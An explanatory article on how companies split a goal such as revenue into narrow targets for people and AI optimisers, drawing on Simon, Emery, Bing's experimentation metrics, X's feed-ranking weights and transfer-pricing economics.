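# Dividing a company's goal into narrow targets that people set and AI systems optimise

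## What does it mean to divide a company's goal between people and AI systems?

A company can pursue a large goal, such as revenue or customer engagement, by breaking it into smaller goals and giving some of them to AI systems. People choose the smaller goals, attach a number to each, and set limits on what a system may do to improve its number. They also decide which goals go to an AI system and which stay with an employee, and afterwards they check whether the company as a whole is better off. This differs from ordinary automation, where people write out the steps, and from handing the whole goal to one general AI agent and letting the agent work out how to reach it.

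The *company-wide objective* is the goal the whole company serves, written G when it is a number to raise. A *sub-objective* is a narrow goal for one part of the company, with its own measure and limits, and its *target* is the number people use to score it. An *optimiser* is any process, human or machine, that searches for actions that score well on a target. A manager who adjusts prices in a spreadsheet every week is an optimiser, and so is a program that bids for advertising space.

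Companies divided their goals into narrower targets long before they used AI. In *The Planning Process and Its Formalization in Computer Models*, Emery (1965) described a firm whose overall objectives are a fair return on capital, reasonable growth and a good name in the community. Nobody can act on those directly, so managers "factor" them into subobjectives, and factor those again, until each is small enough for someone to manage. Emery took much of this from March and Simon's *Organizations* (1958), a book about how people with limited time and knowledge make decisions together. Waites (2026), who applies the same theory to AI agents in *Artificial Organisations*, summarises March and Simon's account: no individual can process all the relevant information, so an organisation splits a hard problem into tractable ones, sends each to someone with the right information, and coordinates the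 answers through its structure.

### An online shop

Take an online shop with four parts that an AI system could run: search, advertising, pricing and e-mail. A million people visit it, 3% of them order, and the average order is worth 50 pounds, so revenue is

1,000,000 × 0.03 × £50 = £1,500,000.

The arrangement then goes like this.

1. People state the company-wide objective. Here G is revenue, although the owners presumably also want to obey the law and still have customers in five years, and the formula has no term for either.
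2. They break G into sub-objectives. The formula suggests one split: advertising works on the number of visitors, search and e-mail on the share who order, pricing on the value of an order.
3. They give each sub-objective a target, limits and an optimiser. The advertising system gets the visitor count, a budget, and a list of claims it must not make. Pricing might stay with a human manager.
4. Each optimiser works on its own target.
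5. People put the parts back to work together, which is *recombination*, and check G itself as well as the four targets.

The last step is necessary even when every target looks healthy. Suppose the advertising system brings in 10% more visitors, but the share who order falls by 12%, from 3% to 2.64%. The shop now has 1,100,000 visitors and 29,040 orders, down from 30,000. Revenue has fallen by 3.2% to £1,452,000, although the advertising system has met its target.

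Uninterested newcomers alone can't account for this. If the extra 100,000 visitors had bought nothing and the original million had behaved as before, the shop would still have its 30,000 orders, and the share of visitors who ordered would have dropped by only about 9%. So if advertising is the cause, the shop must also have lost some buyers it used to have. Perhaps the system moved its budget from people who were likely to buy to people whose clicks cost less, which would still raise the visitor count.

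The visitor count is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people use in place of what they want. Emery called these surrogates and thought firms could not do without them, but he recognised that they can distort behaviour. If a company measures morale by the number of grievances the union files, a foreman can lower the number by browbeating the staff or making quiet deals with them. If it measures research by patent disclosures, the research director has a reason to pick trivial projects that will probably yield a patent. *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone is under pressure to improve it.

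The revenue formula also makes step 2 look easier than it is. Emery knew of no method for factoring a company's objectives optimally, and the economist Herbert Simon, March's co-author, had seen early on how much the split depends on who makes it. In *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled a 1934–35 field study of Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran jointly. The two heads quarrelled continually over how much to spend on maintenance and how much on supervising play, although they seemed to agree on the objectives and neither seemed to be trying to expand his own department. They couldn't compare what an extra dollar would achieve in each use, as economics textbooks recommended, because nobody had a measurable relation between dollars and good recreation. So each fell back on a goal he could connect with actions.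 One saw a playground as a green space in a grey city, and the other saw it as a place where children play together with adult guidance.

Simon and a colleague later gave executives a written business case and asked what the company's main problem was. Sales and accounting executives mostly said it was sales, and manufacturing executives said it was internal organisation. Whoever picks the shop's four targets will also bring their own professional background to the choice, and the AI systems will then work on the targets as written.

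### Steps and scores

People who talk about dividing work among AI systems usually mean dividing a *task*, or list of steps. Dividing an *objective* means giving the systems scores to raise. For example, "Draft the newsletter, send it to last month's customers at nine" divides a task, while "Raise the number of orders that come from e-mail, with at most two messages per customer a week" divides an objective. Real instructions often mix the two. Emery drew nearly the same distinction between procedural plans, which set out the sequence of actions, and declarative plans, which specify only the outcome and leave the method to whoever carries them out.

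A set of steps usually goes wrong because someone performs one badly, whereas an optimiser given a score may find a way to reach it that nobody had thought of. That possibility is both the reason to use an optimiser and the reason to worry about one.

Current designs for *language-model agents* are good examples of the task version. Such an agent is a program that uses a language model (a system trained on large amounts of text to produce text) to choose and take actions over many steps, such as searching files, running code or sending messages. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) describes two common ways to build medical systems from these agents. One splits the work by field of knowledge, with agents that mimic medical specialists and a final step that pools their opinions. The other splits it by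 stage in a fixed workflow, which makes errors easier to trace and rules easier to enforce. In either design, an agent can do its part without a numerical target of its own.

An optimiser with a numerical target needs a way to learn which actions change that number. The simplest is a *controlled experiment*, or *A/B test*. The shop shows one version of a page to a random group of visitors and another version to a second group, then compares the results. *Reinforcement learning* automates trial and error. A system tries actions, receives a numerical reward after them, and adjusts itself so that actions with high rewards become more likely. If the shop trains a system this way, the target becomes the reward. Xian and colleagues compare agents with a for-profit company and treat the reward function as the equivalent of the company's contracts and incentives. The comparison is fair up to a point,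 but an employee usually has some idea of what a bonus is meant to achieve, and a numerical reward doesn't include that information.

### Four ways of being narrow

People use the word "narrow" loosely for AI systems. For this arrangement it helps to separate four things, with the shop's advertising system as the example for each.

- What it may act on. It can change bids, audiences and wording, and it has no access to prices or to the site itself.
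- What score it works for. It has the visitor count, and revenue is somebody else's concern.
- How far ahead it looks. Visits this week count, and whether a visitor comes back next spring does not.
- What it knows. It receives clicks and costs, and it does not receive the customer database or the company's plans.

A system can be narrow in one of these respects and very broad in another. For example, a language-model agent might be narrow only in its target, clicks on e-mails, while having read much of the internet and holding a login to the customer records. A small target does little to restrain a system that has many ways of reaching it, so most of the safety people hope to get from narrowness has to come from the other three respects.

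The information a system can access is perhaps the easiest to overlook, and software can restrict it quite strictly. Waites built a document-writing system in which one agent drafts, another checks the draft's claims against the sources, and a third judges the quality of the argument without access to the sources. The program never gives the third agent the source files, so the separation doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction, whereas a company that separates two human departments has to trust people not to share information.

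Waites contrasts this with the usual aim of *alignment* research, which tries to get AI systems to pursue what people intend. Most of that research has tried to make single systems reliable. Human institutions mostly separate duties and have people check each other's work, rather than depend on each person being reliable. Dividing a company's goal borrows this approach, but it still requires some alignment, because each system has to respect its limits even when breaking them would raise its score.

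Limits also have a drawback, because they sort plans only into acceptable and unacceptable. In Emery's example, a manager caps the stock a company may hold at 5 million dollars. The cap rules out a plan that would need another million dollars of stock but would cut the rate at which items run out from 12% to 8%. The manager might gladly spend the extra million after comparing the two plans, but because of the cap, nobody presents that choice.

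### Why divide at all

The oldest reason for dividing a goal is that people can't attend to everything. Simon wrote in 1971 that a wealth of information creates "a poverty of attention" (quoted in Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and Organizations*). In his Nobel lecture, Simon listed ways people make decisions that would otherwise be impossible. They settle for a good enough option instead of the best one, replace an abstract goal with subgoals whose achievement they can see and measure, and divide the decisions among specialists. He went on to describe large organisations as machinery for coping with the limits of the human mind.

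It is less clear how far the argument from limited attention applies to AI. Waites argues that language-model agents have a similar limit, since each can hold only so much text in view at once. But an AI system can read far more in an hour than a manager can in a month. Emery thought that splitting objectives always creates coordination problems, so each part should be as large as the organisation can handle, and a task that was manageable whole "would not be factored". If an AI system can manage the whole shop, its own attention is no longer a reason to divide the work, though the limited attention of the people who supervise it still is.

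One reason to set narrow targets, for both people and machines, is that they give faster feedback. Profit arrives late and has many causes. Emery recommended scoring managers on measures such as market share and staff turnover as well as profit, because these give an early indication of future profits. He compared this to chess, where a player cannot follow every line to the end of the game and so judges the position a few moves ahead.

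*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) uses the example of a safe to show how much searching an intermediate signal can save. The safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each. A burglar who learns only whether the door opens must expect to try half of the 100¹⁰ combinations, or fifty billion billion. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time, in about 500 tries. A good target works like the click. The saving depends on each dial's correct setting being independent of the others, and on the click being accurate.

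The remaining reason is that people can check a small part. If one system runs the entire shop and revenue falls, someone has to work out which of its thousands of decisions caused the fall. If the advertising system can change only advertisements, people have fewer decisions to check, and they can switch that system off without stopping the rest of the shop. Emery wanted a control system to do this checking routinely by comparing results with the plan, flagging any deviation beyond a set tolerance, and finding its source.

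### The two watchmakers

Simon's best-known argument for building things out of parts is a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Both make watches of about 1,000 pieces, and customers often phone them while they work. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart when he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora joins ten pieces into a stable unit, ten of those units into a larger one, and ten of the larger units into a watch. He loses only a few pieces of work when the phone rings, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

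Suppose each man has a one in a hundred chance of being interrupted whenever he adds a piece. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small units, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), but about nine in ten of his attempts succeed. Tempus has only one assembly to complete, but he succeeds 44 times in a million. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about four thousand times as long as Hora to make a watch. An exact count gives closer to two thousand, mostly because Simon counted five pieces of work for each of Hora's attempts when a finished unit takes ten, but this difference doesn't affect the argument.

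The parable shows why finished parts are worth having when things go wrong. It doesn't show that a company's parts can be optimised separately, because improving one of Hora's units never makes another worse. Simon dealt with such effects in a further idea, the *nearly decomposable system*, in which the parts affect each other much more weakly than the pieces inside each part affect one another.

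The illustration is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, the temperatures within each room have evened out, but the rooms still differ. After several days, the whole building is at one temperature. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run and is affected only by the other rooms' aggregate behaviour in the long run, when one thermometer per room is enough to follow what happens. In a table of heat-flow rates between each pair of cubicles, the large numbers all fall in blocks, one per room, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small amount ε.

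Simon thought departments in a company work much like the rooms in the building, since people mostly deal with a few colleagues nearby. If that is right, the person who sets the shop's prices needs to know roughly how many visitors are coming and what sort they are, but not how each advertisement is worded. However, a week's experiment can correctly find that one part had no effect on another that week, yet miss an effect that builds up slowly, like heat leaking through a wall.

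Scholars disagree about how common nearly decomposable systems are. Simon granted that they are a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems, but held that they are common in nature and society. The philosopher Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of *The architecture of complexity*, admired the paper but found this assumption "a little optimistic". Cilliers argued that the connections that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear, so nobody can say in general what their effects will be, and a link that looks weak may matter a great deal.

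How much a company's parts depend on each other is partly a matter of design, and managers can make them more independent. Emery listed the usual means, which are to put closely linked activities under the same supervisor, standardise what passes between departments, hold buffer stocks, and give each unit some slack. All of these cost money, and Emery thought no amount of spending could make the parts completely independent. The dependence that remains is *coupling*, the degree to which a change in one part alters what is best for another. In Emery's account, managers cope by planning as though most of it did not exist, which works as long as that assumption is nearly true. In the shop it was not close enough to true, because the advertising system also determined, in effect, who would see the prices.

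## How do companies turn revenue or engagement into targets?

A company that wants an AI system to help raise revenue rarely trains it on revenue itself. People start with the yearly goal and, in stages, replace each number with a narrower one that a team or a program can change within days. In the online shop, the stages might look like this.

| Stage | In the shop | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
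| Yearly goal | Raise revenue by 10% | Directors and senior executives |
| Metric tree | Revenue = visitors × share who order × average order | Executives and analysts |
| Team target | Search team: raise the share who order from 3% to 3.1% | Product managers, with the team |
| Test criterion | Orders per visitor in a two-week experiment, with pages no slower | Analysts |
| Training signal | Whether a shopper clicked or bought each product on the page | Engineers |

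A *metric tree* is a diagram with the company-wide objective at the top and the numbers that feed into it on branches below. Some branches are arithmetic, like the revenue formula, and others are beliefs about causes. For example, the search team might put page speed under the share of visitors who order because it thinks faster pages sell more. Both kinds of branch look the same on the diagram, even though the team's belief may be wrong.

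In the last row, the system is trained to predict clicks and purchases, and the 10% isn't used in its training. Whether better predictions help with the 10% depends on every choice in the rows above.

Several teams can also share one number. In *Measuring Metrics* (2016), Dmitriev and Wu, who worked on the metrics of Microsoft's search engine Bing, give the example of a search engine that uses a quality score called NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). To compute it, people rate how well each result answers a query. A program adds up the ratings, giving less weight to results lower on the page, and divides the sum by the sum for the best possible order. Suppose three results have ratings of 3, 2 and 0, and second place has 63% of the weight of first place. The best order scores 3 + 0.63 × 2 = 4.26. If the engine swaps the top two results, its order scores 2 + 0.63 × 3 = 3.89, so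 its NDCG is about 0.91.

The company then expects each team to contribute a set amount to the overall improvement in NDCG. Separate teams crawl the web, index pages, rank them and correct spelling. Because the teams share a score, the spelling team can't meet its target with corrections that make the results worse, but someone still has to work out how much of any rise each team caused.

Choosing the shared score is also difficult. Dmitriev and Wu discuss a simple definition of a successful search, in which the user clicks a result and stays on it for more than 30 seconds. This fits many searches, but someone who types "time in Rome Italy" wants to see the time on the results page without clicking, and someone browsing for new films may look at many pages briefly. If the company used this definition as a goal, a team that added a useful clock to the results page could lower the company's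 score.

### The bug that raised revenue

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a worse problem with Bing's goals. The long-term goals of Bing's top executives included revenue per search and query share, which is Bing's portion of all the queries people send to search engines in a month. Many projects had incentives to raise these numbers.

A bug in an experiment gave some users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. Anyone who judged the experiment by those two metrics would have concluded that it was very successful.

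Queries rose because people who couldn't find an answer searched again. They also clicked on more advertisements, because the advertisements were now more relevant compared with the results around them. Kohavi and colleagues liken this to a shop that raises its prices, takes more money for a while, and later loses customers to its competitors.

To find a better measure, they split the number of queries into three factors:

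queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. All three factors raise the total equally well, but they mean quite different things for the user.

Sessions per user should rise, since satisfied people come back more often. Kohavi and colleagues call this the key number to increase in experiments.

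Queries per session should fall, as long as the person still completes the task, because someone who needs one query has had a better experience than someone who needs four. The condition matters because the number also falls when people give up. Bing's actual goal was fewer queries per task, but a program can't easily tell where one task ends and the next begins, so the metric uses sessions instead.

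The number of users per month should rise too, but the experiment can't show whether it does. The experimenters set each group's share of users, so two equal groups stay about the same size whether the change is good or bad. Bing therefore had to assume that a better experience would eventually bring in more people.

The total number of queries can mislead. Suppose 1,000 people each have 10 sessions a month with 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. A bug that worsens the results raises queries per session to 2.2 and the total to 22,000. Later, the poor results put people off and they have only 9 sessions a month, so the total drops to 19,800, lower than before the bug. A short experiment could easily end before the drop and show only the increase.

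People use a number called the *overall evaluation criterion* to decide whether a tested change goes ahead. It can be a single metric or a weighted combination of several. Kohavi and colleagues warn against any criterion that a team can easily improve by doing something clearly wrong for the business. Queries and revenue per user were both such criteria for a search engine.

Revenue can be a good criterion in other cases. Microsoft tested six designs of a "Find a home" box on its property site, where it earned a fee for each visitor it sent to a partner. The winning design increased clicks, which raised revenue per user by almost 10%. The extra clicks probably meant that more people had found what they came for.

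Bing's staff later built a system for testing metrics. They collected past experiments, including some with bugs that they knew had hurt users, and labelled each as good or bad for users. An analyst could then compute a new metric on the old experiments and see whether it matched the labels.

A panel of analysts labelled each experiment after going through it with its owner and looking at user studies and feedback, because labels based only on existing metrics would have favoured those metrics. The panel also couldn't rely on whether Bing had adopted the change, since Bing ran many experiments only to learn something, and some changes that went live had no effect on users. Dmitriev and Wu call the labelling slow and expensive. Through it, people decided what counted as good for users, and the software relied on their decisions.

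### Guardrail metrics

Kohavi and colleagues still wanted Bing to earn more money, as long as engagement measures such as sessions per user did not get worse. A measure that must not get worse while a team improves another is called a *guardrail metric*.

Kohavi (2013), in *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing*, describes a feature that let advertisers add links to particular parts of their sites. The feature had to raise average revenue per user without worsening the main engagement metrics. In the experiment, revenue rose but the user metrics got worse, probably because the links took up more of the page. Bing kept the links and showed fewer advertisements per query on average. The feature still raised revenue by tens of millions of dollars a year, with a neutral effect on users.

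A limit can do harm, as Emery's cap on stock did by hiding a better plan from the manager. At Bing, the failed guardrail led people to look for a better design, presumably because they could see both numbers and were free to change the feature.

People couldn't watch every guardrail themselves. More than 250 experiments ran on Bing on a typical day, and almost every user was in about 15 of them. A program e-mailed the owners of experiments that were doing badly and shut down those that did the most damage to key metrics.

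### How a feed adds up predicted actions

A social feed or a shop's search page needs a score for every item it might show, and it needs the scores almost at once. Many large systems produce them in two steps. A model predicts how likely the user is to take each of several actions, and a formula then multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

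*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the predictions as forecasts and the weights as the platform's judgment. A forecast can be checked against what users do, but data on their behaviour can't settle how much a reply is worth to the company compared with a like.

The social network X is a useful example because it publishes much of its ranking code. In May 2026, X (2026) listed fifteen actions that its model predicts for the "For You" feed, from likes and replies to blocks and reports, with negative weights on the unwelcome ones. The model learns from what each user has liked, replied to and shared, and engineers no longer tell it which features of a post to look at. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X published the working weights on 13 August. TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering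 Algorithms*, also noted that the new code included the parameters for weighting signals.

*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the released code, counts about sixty predictions for each post. In that version of the code, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and a report −234. In a simplified example with only likes and replies, the model might give a user a 20% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, compared with an 8% chance of liking post B and a 3% chance of replying to it.

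- Post A: 0.5 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15
- Post B: 0.5 × 0.08 + 5 × 0.03 = 0.19

B ranks higher in the feed. If X cut the reply weight to 2, A would score 0.12 and B 0.10, so A would rank higher even with the same predictions. Li and Gao report that X lowered this weight from 13.5 in the 2023 code to 5 in August 2026.

Even a 0.1% chance of a report would take 0.234 off B's score and push it below zero. The formula uses the chance that this viewer will report or like the post, not the number of reports or likes it gets, so some people were wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes.

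Not every weight is purely a value judgment, as the report weight shows. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* cites an explanation in X's code that the weights also allow for how common each action is. Reports are so rare that even a worrying probability of one is tiny and needs a large multiplier to affect the score. The −234 therefore reflects both X's view of reports and a correction for scale, and an outsider can't easily separate the two.

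People have also chosen rules that apply after the sum. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. If two users follow each other, the reply weight on their original posts is 20 instead of 5.

Platforms often adjust these weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* observed of the 2023 release. Mick, an X user who has followed the releases since, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, and that a like now has a weight of 0.708. Nobody seems to have confirmed these figures. If they and the earlier figure of 0.5 for a like are right, a "not interested" went from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times. In a simple sum, only the ratios between weights affect the order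 of posts, so the penalty would have become weaker relative to likes even though its number grew.

Outsiders can check only part of this. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found 13 places in X's older 2025 release where the running code depended on a model, service, list or setting that X had left out. In that release, the factor for accounts the user doesn't follow had a default of 0.75, but X could override it in the live system. The August release filled in many missing numbers, but publishing code doesn't prove that the company runs it.

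A company chooses the shape of the formula as well as its weights. If the formula is a sum, many predicted likes can make up for a lack of predicted replies. In a study of misinformation, Li and Gao simulated a rule that holds back a post's score until it has enough predicted replies and quotes. This rule reduced the advantage of low-credibility posts, whereas changing the weights did little or made matters worse. The formula's shape may therefore matter more than its weights.

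*Joint Optimization of Relevance and Engagement in Multi-Task Ranking for E-Commerce* (2026) describes a similar weighted sum for a shop's product search. It combines the chances of a click, an addition to the basket and a purchase with a score for how well the product matches the query. The four weights add up to one, and the weight for relevance is whatever remains after the other three are set, so if the team raises the weight for purchases and leaves clicks and basket additions alone, the weight for relevance falls. The team tuned the weights with tests on past data and several live trials.

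### Who chooses the weights?

For years, people at many companies chose the weights by analysing past data and running repeated experiments, then applied one set to everybody for long periods. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) describes this practice and its replacement at Pinterest, a site where people save and share images. Each time a user opens a page, a reinforcement-learning system picks the weights. Two users with the same predictions could see the same images in a different order.

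Other companies automate the choice in different ways. *ACT* (2025) presents a program that tries combinations of weights on a grid and rejects those predicted to breach a guardrail. It then picks the remaining combination with the smallest weights overall. It repeats the search regularly, for example daily, because users and the rest of the system keep changing. *AgenticRecTune* (2026) uses a group of AI agents to do the tuning. In live tests, settings they found raised a measure of diversity by 3.43% and also raised two engagement metrics.

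With systems like these, people specify which results a good set of weights should produce, and a program finds the weights, so people no longer have to decide how much a reply should count. This saves a lot of work, but people now have to build the judgment they used when setting weights by hand into the metrics and guardrails. If an engineer once kept a weight low out of a vague feeling that users would get tired of something, the program can't account for that unless someone turns it into a number.

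Long-term value is especially hard to turn into a target because the shop wants customers who will still be buying next year, but has to choose today's weights with this week's data. One option is to look for weights that improve measures of retention (whether people keep coming back) while keeping short-term engagement level. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) does this after adding predictions about later outcomes to the usual weighted sum. It searches for the weights separately from training the model, which makes it easier to add new predictions or enforce limits on the product.

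A stand-in for long-term value can also mislead in subtle ways. *DCEO* (2026), a paper on shop search, discusses how often users dislike an item. Suppose a shopper sees 100 items a day and dislikes 5. The shop improves its ranking, and the shopper enjoys browsing more, so they now see 150 items a day and dislike 6. Judged by the daily count, search has got worse, even though the share of items disliked has fallen from 5% to 4%.

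*DCEO* rejects the rate too, because it also depends on how many items people see. A shopper who browses for longer may reach items that match less well, which raises the rate even if every page has improved. The paper instead proposes using the expected rate over a fixed number of items, which longer browsing can't distort.

### When better predictions bring no more bookings

The weights are useful only if the predictions are reasonably good, so companies work hard to make them accurate. But in a 2019 study of about 150 machine-learning models at the travel site Booking.com, Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez found that a more accurate model did not necessarily bring in more business.

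*150 Successful Machine Learning Models* compares successful models with proposed replacements by accuracy on unseen data and by a randomised trial on a business metric such as conversion, the share of visitors who book. Gains in accuracy showed no correlation with gains in the business metric, according to Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, a set of slides on the study.

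*150 successful machine learning models*, a summary of the same study, lists several possible reasons. There may be no more business to win from that part of the site, however good the model gets. The old and new models may agree about most visitors, so few people see a difference. The model may have become very good at a proxy, such as getting clicks, that doesn't lead to bookings. Some visitors also find very accurate predictions unsettling.

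Booking.com also considered speed. When it deliberately slowed its site by about 30%, conversion fell by about 0.5%. A better model can therefore lose more bookings than it gains if it takes longer to answer.

This result comes from comparing new models with ones that had already proved successful, so it provides little evidence about a company's first attempt. Booking.com also found that its machine-learning projects tended to bring higher returns than its other successful projects. Disappointing changes are common at other companies too. At Microsoft, only about a third of tested ideas improved their target metric, and Kohavi reported that the share at Bing was lower.

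More recent work shows that gains on past data can carry over to live use, though not always to the whole site. In *Weight Coding*, a 2026 study, AI agents edited the internal parameters (not the ranking weights) of a model that fetches images for Pinterest. The researchers chose six versions because they were better at finding images that users had engaged with in any way. Each then ran for about a week in a live test with groups of around 10 million users.

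All six raised the number of closeups per image shown (a closeup is when a user opens an image to see it larger). This was because closeups dominated the data, so a target of "all engagement" mostly meant closeups. To get more saves, the researchers had to write a different objective that rewarded saves and penalised clicks.

Some of the edited model's gain was also engagement taken from other models. The ranking system placed its images so high that other models' images got a smaller share of the views and less engagement. The gain measured for the edited model was therefore larger than the gain for Pinterest as a whole. In separate experiments, edits to models at a later stage produced strong gains across the site. Booking.com ran its trials partly to catch accuracy gains that didn't improve business results. Pinterest's gains did reach live users, but the researchers still had to check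 how much of the engagement had moved from other models' images.

### Advertising with only a goal and a budget

Online advertisers can now leave most of the steps between a goal and an individual advertisement to the platform. With Google's Performance Max or Meta's Advantage+ campaigns, the advertiser chooses a goal such as sales, sets a budget, and usually supplies a list of products with some text and pictures. The platform's systems then choose who sees an advertisement, where it appears, how much to bid for each showing, and which words go with which picture.

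In a May 2025 interview, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described a further step in which a business would state its objective and connect its bank account, and would not need to provide advertisements, pick an audience or measure the results. Giving up measurement is perhaps the most serious change, because the company selling the advertising would also report how well it worked.

A shop that uses such a system hands over choices that its marketing staff used to make every day. The shop still sets the budget, some exclusions, and what counts as a result, and that definition now matters much more. Suppose the shop has £1,000 to spend on advertising to two possible audiences. Each order from the first costs £10 in advertising and brings in £20, while each order from the second costs £20 and brings in £60. If the shop sets the system to get as many orders as possible, it should choose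 the first audience, for 100 orders and £2,000 in revenue. The second would have brought 50 orders and £3,000. A marketing manager choosing the audiences might have noticed the difference in revenue, but that choice is now left to a system set to maximise orders.

Kohavi and colleagues saw a similar risk in 2012, when search engines paid for advertisements to attract users. A natural way to set the bids was to favour advertisements whose visitors went on to make many queries. But visitors may make many queries because they are frustrated, so an automated bidder with that target could spend its budget attracting people whom the search engine serves badly.

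## When does improving each part improve the whole?

Suppose a company owns a bakery in Leeds and a bicycle workshop in Bristol, with separate staff, customers and budgets. Its total profit is

G = G₁(x₁) + G₂(x₂),

where x₁ stands for everything the bakery decides and x₂ for everything the workshop decides. If one optimiser finds the x₁ that makes G₁ as large as possible, and another does the same for x₂ and G₂, the company has the highest total it can get, because no other choice would raise either term. The two optimisers never need to communicate. An objective is *separable* when it splits into a sum like this and each part affects only its own term.

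The online shop's revenue is visitors × share who order × average order. People could optimise these factors separately if changing one didn't affect the others and changes were free, because raising one factor raises revenue whatever the other two are.

That stops being true once a change costs money. If 3% of visitors order and the average order is £50, each visitor brings in £1.50, so an advertising system that pays £1.20 for each extra visitor adds 30p. If the share who order drops to 2%, each visitor brings in only £1, and the same advertisement loses 20p. Whether the advertisement is worth buying therefore depends on the share of visitors who order, and this coupling exists even if advertising has no effect on that share.

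### Which parts affect which

*Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) gives a simple way to record coupling, called a *dependency graph*. The paper writes the goal as a loss F, a number to lower instead of raise, and splits F into terms that each depend on only some of the parts. The graph has a dot for each part and a line between any two parts that appear in the same term.

One example from the paper is F = (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₁ − x₃)². In the shop, x₁ could be the price of a kettle on the site, x₂ the price in its advertisements and x₃ the price in its e-mails. The loss then grows when customers find a different price on the site from the one they were promised. The graph connects pricing to both advertising and e-mail, but doesn't connect advertising to e-mail.

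Suppose the site charges £30 while the advertisements and e-mails both say £34. The loss is 16 + 16 = 32. If advertising corrects its price to £30, the loss falls by 16, and if e-mail does the same, it falls by another 16. The gains add up exactly because no term in the loss contains both advertising and e-mail. Pricing alone could also remove the whole loss by raising the site's price to £34. But if all three correct at once, the site moves to £34, the other two move to £30, and the loss is 32 again.

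Ilin and Richtárik colour the dots so that no line joins two of the same colour. Parts that share a colour can safely change at the same time. The kettle example needs two colours, one for pricing and one for the other two parts. If every part is linked to every other, each needs its own colour, and only one can safely change at a time. The bakery and the workshop have no line between them, so one colour is enough.

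### Two divisions that each maximise their own profit

Coupling can cost a company a lot of money even when only two parts are involved and both do their jobs well. Suppose one division makes a product at a cost of 20 per unit and another sells it to the public. At a retail price of p, customers buy 100 − p units.

If one owner sets the price, the profit is (p − 20)(100 − p). This is highest at p = 60, halfway between the cost and the price at which nobody buys. The company sells 40 units, makes 40 on each, and earns 1,600.

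Suppose the making division charges the selling division an internal price t, and the company scores each division on its own profit. The selling division treats t as its cost, so its profit is (p − t)(100 − p). This is highest at p = (100 + t)/2, and at that price it needs (100 − t)/2 units. The making division can predict this, so it chooses t to maximise its own profit, (t − 20)(100 − t)/2, which is highest at t = 60.

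| Arrangement | Internal price | Retail price | Units sold | Making division earns | Selling division earns | Company earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One owner | none | 60 | 40 | – | – | 1,600 |
| Each division maximises its own profit | 60 | 80 | 20 | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Internal price equals cost | 20 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 1,600 | 1,600 |

The company loses a quarter of its profit, and customers pay 80 instead of 60. Economists call this *double marginalisation*, because each division adds its own margin to the price. A teaching note from MIT OpenCourseWare works through the same problem with a newspaper company and a newsstand, neither of which has any costs. They earn a total of 1,875 as separate firms and 2,500 as one, so separation again loses a quarter of the profit.

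Neither division has made a mistake by its own measure. If the selling division cut its price to 70, it would sell 30 units, but its own profit, which is all its score counts, would fall from 400 to 300. The making division's profit would rise from 800 to 1,200, so the company would gain 300.

An internal price like t is a *transfer price*, and the classic analysis is Hirshleifer's *On the Economics of Transfer Pricing* (1956). When the selling division has no other source for the product, the right transfer price is the making division's *marginal cost*, the cost of one more unit. At that price, 20 in the example, the selling division faces the company's true cost, so it chooses a retail price of 60 and the company earns 1,600 again.

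But the making division's scorecard now shows no profit, and the selling division appears to earn everything. If someone closed the making division on that evidence, the company would lose the whole 1,600.

Enzer (1975), in *The Static Theory of Transfer Pricing*, pointed out that the division that makes the product can even show a loss. This happens when each further unit is cheaper to make than the one before, because the transfer price is then lower than the average cost. If marginal cost rises with volume instead, the selling division can push the transfer price down by ordering less than it should, which raises its own profit and lowers the company's. To prevent this, head office has to tell the selling division, in effect, how much to buy, so the division no longer makes that decision itself.

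Enzer's remedy was to charge for the whole order at what it cost to make, plus or minus a fixed sum. With a fixed sum of 800, each division in the example would earn 800 and the company 1,600. However, the making division then gets its costs back plus 800 however well it works, so its profit doesn't show how well it performs.

Hirshleifer also considered products that companies trade in a competitive outside market, for which the right transfer price is the market price. Eden (2018), in *The Economics of Transfer Pricing*, explains that this rule fails when the divisions' costs or sales depend on each other, for example because they share equipment or because customers buy their products together. The right price then differs from the market price, and managers can't simply look it up. Eden considers such dependence normal in multinational companies.

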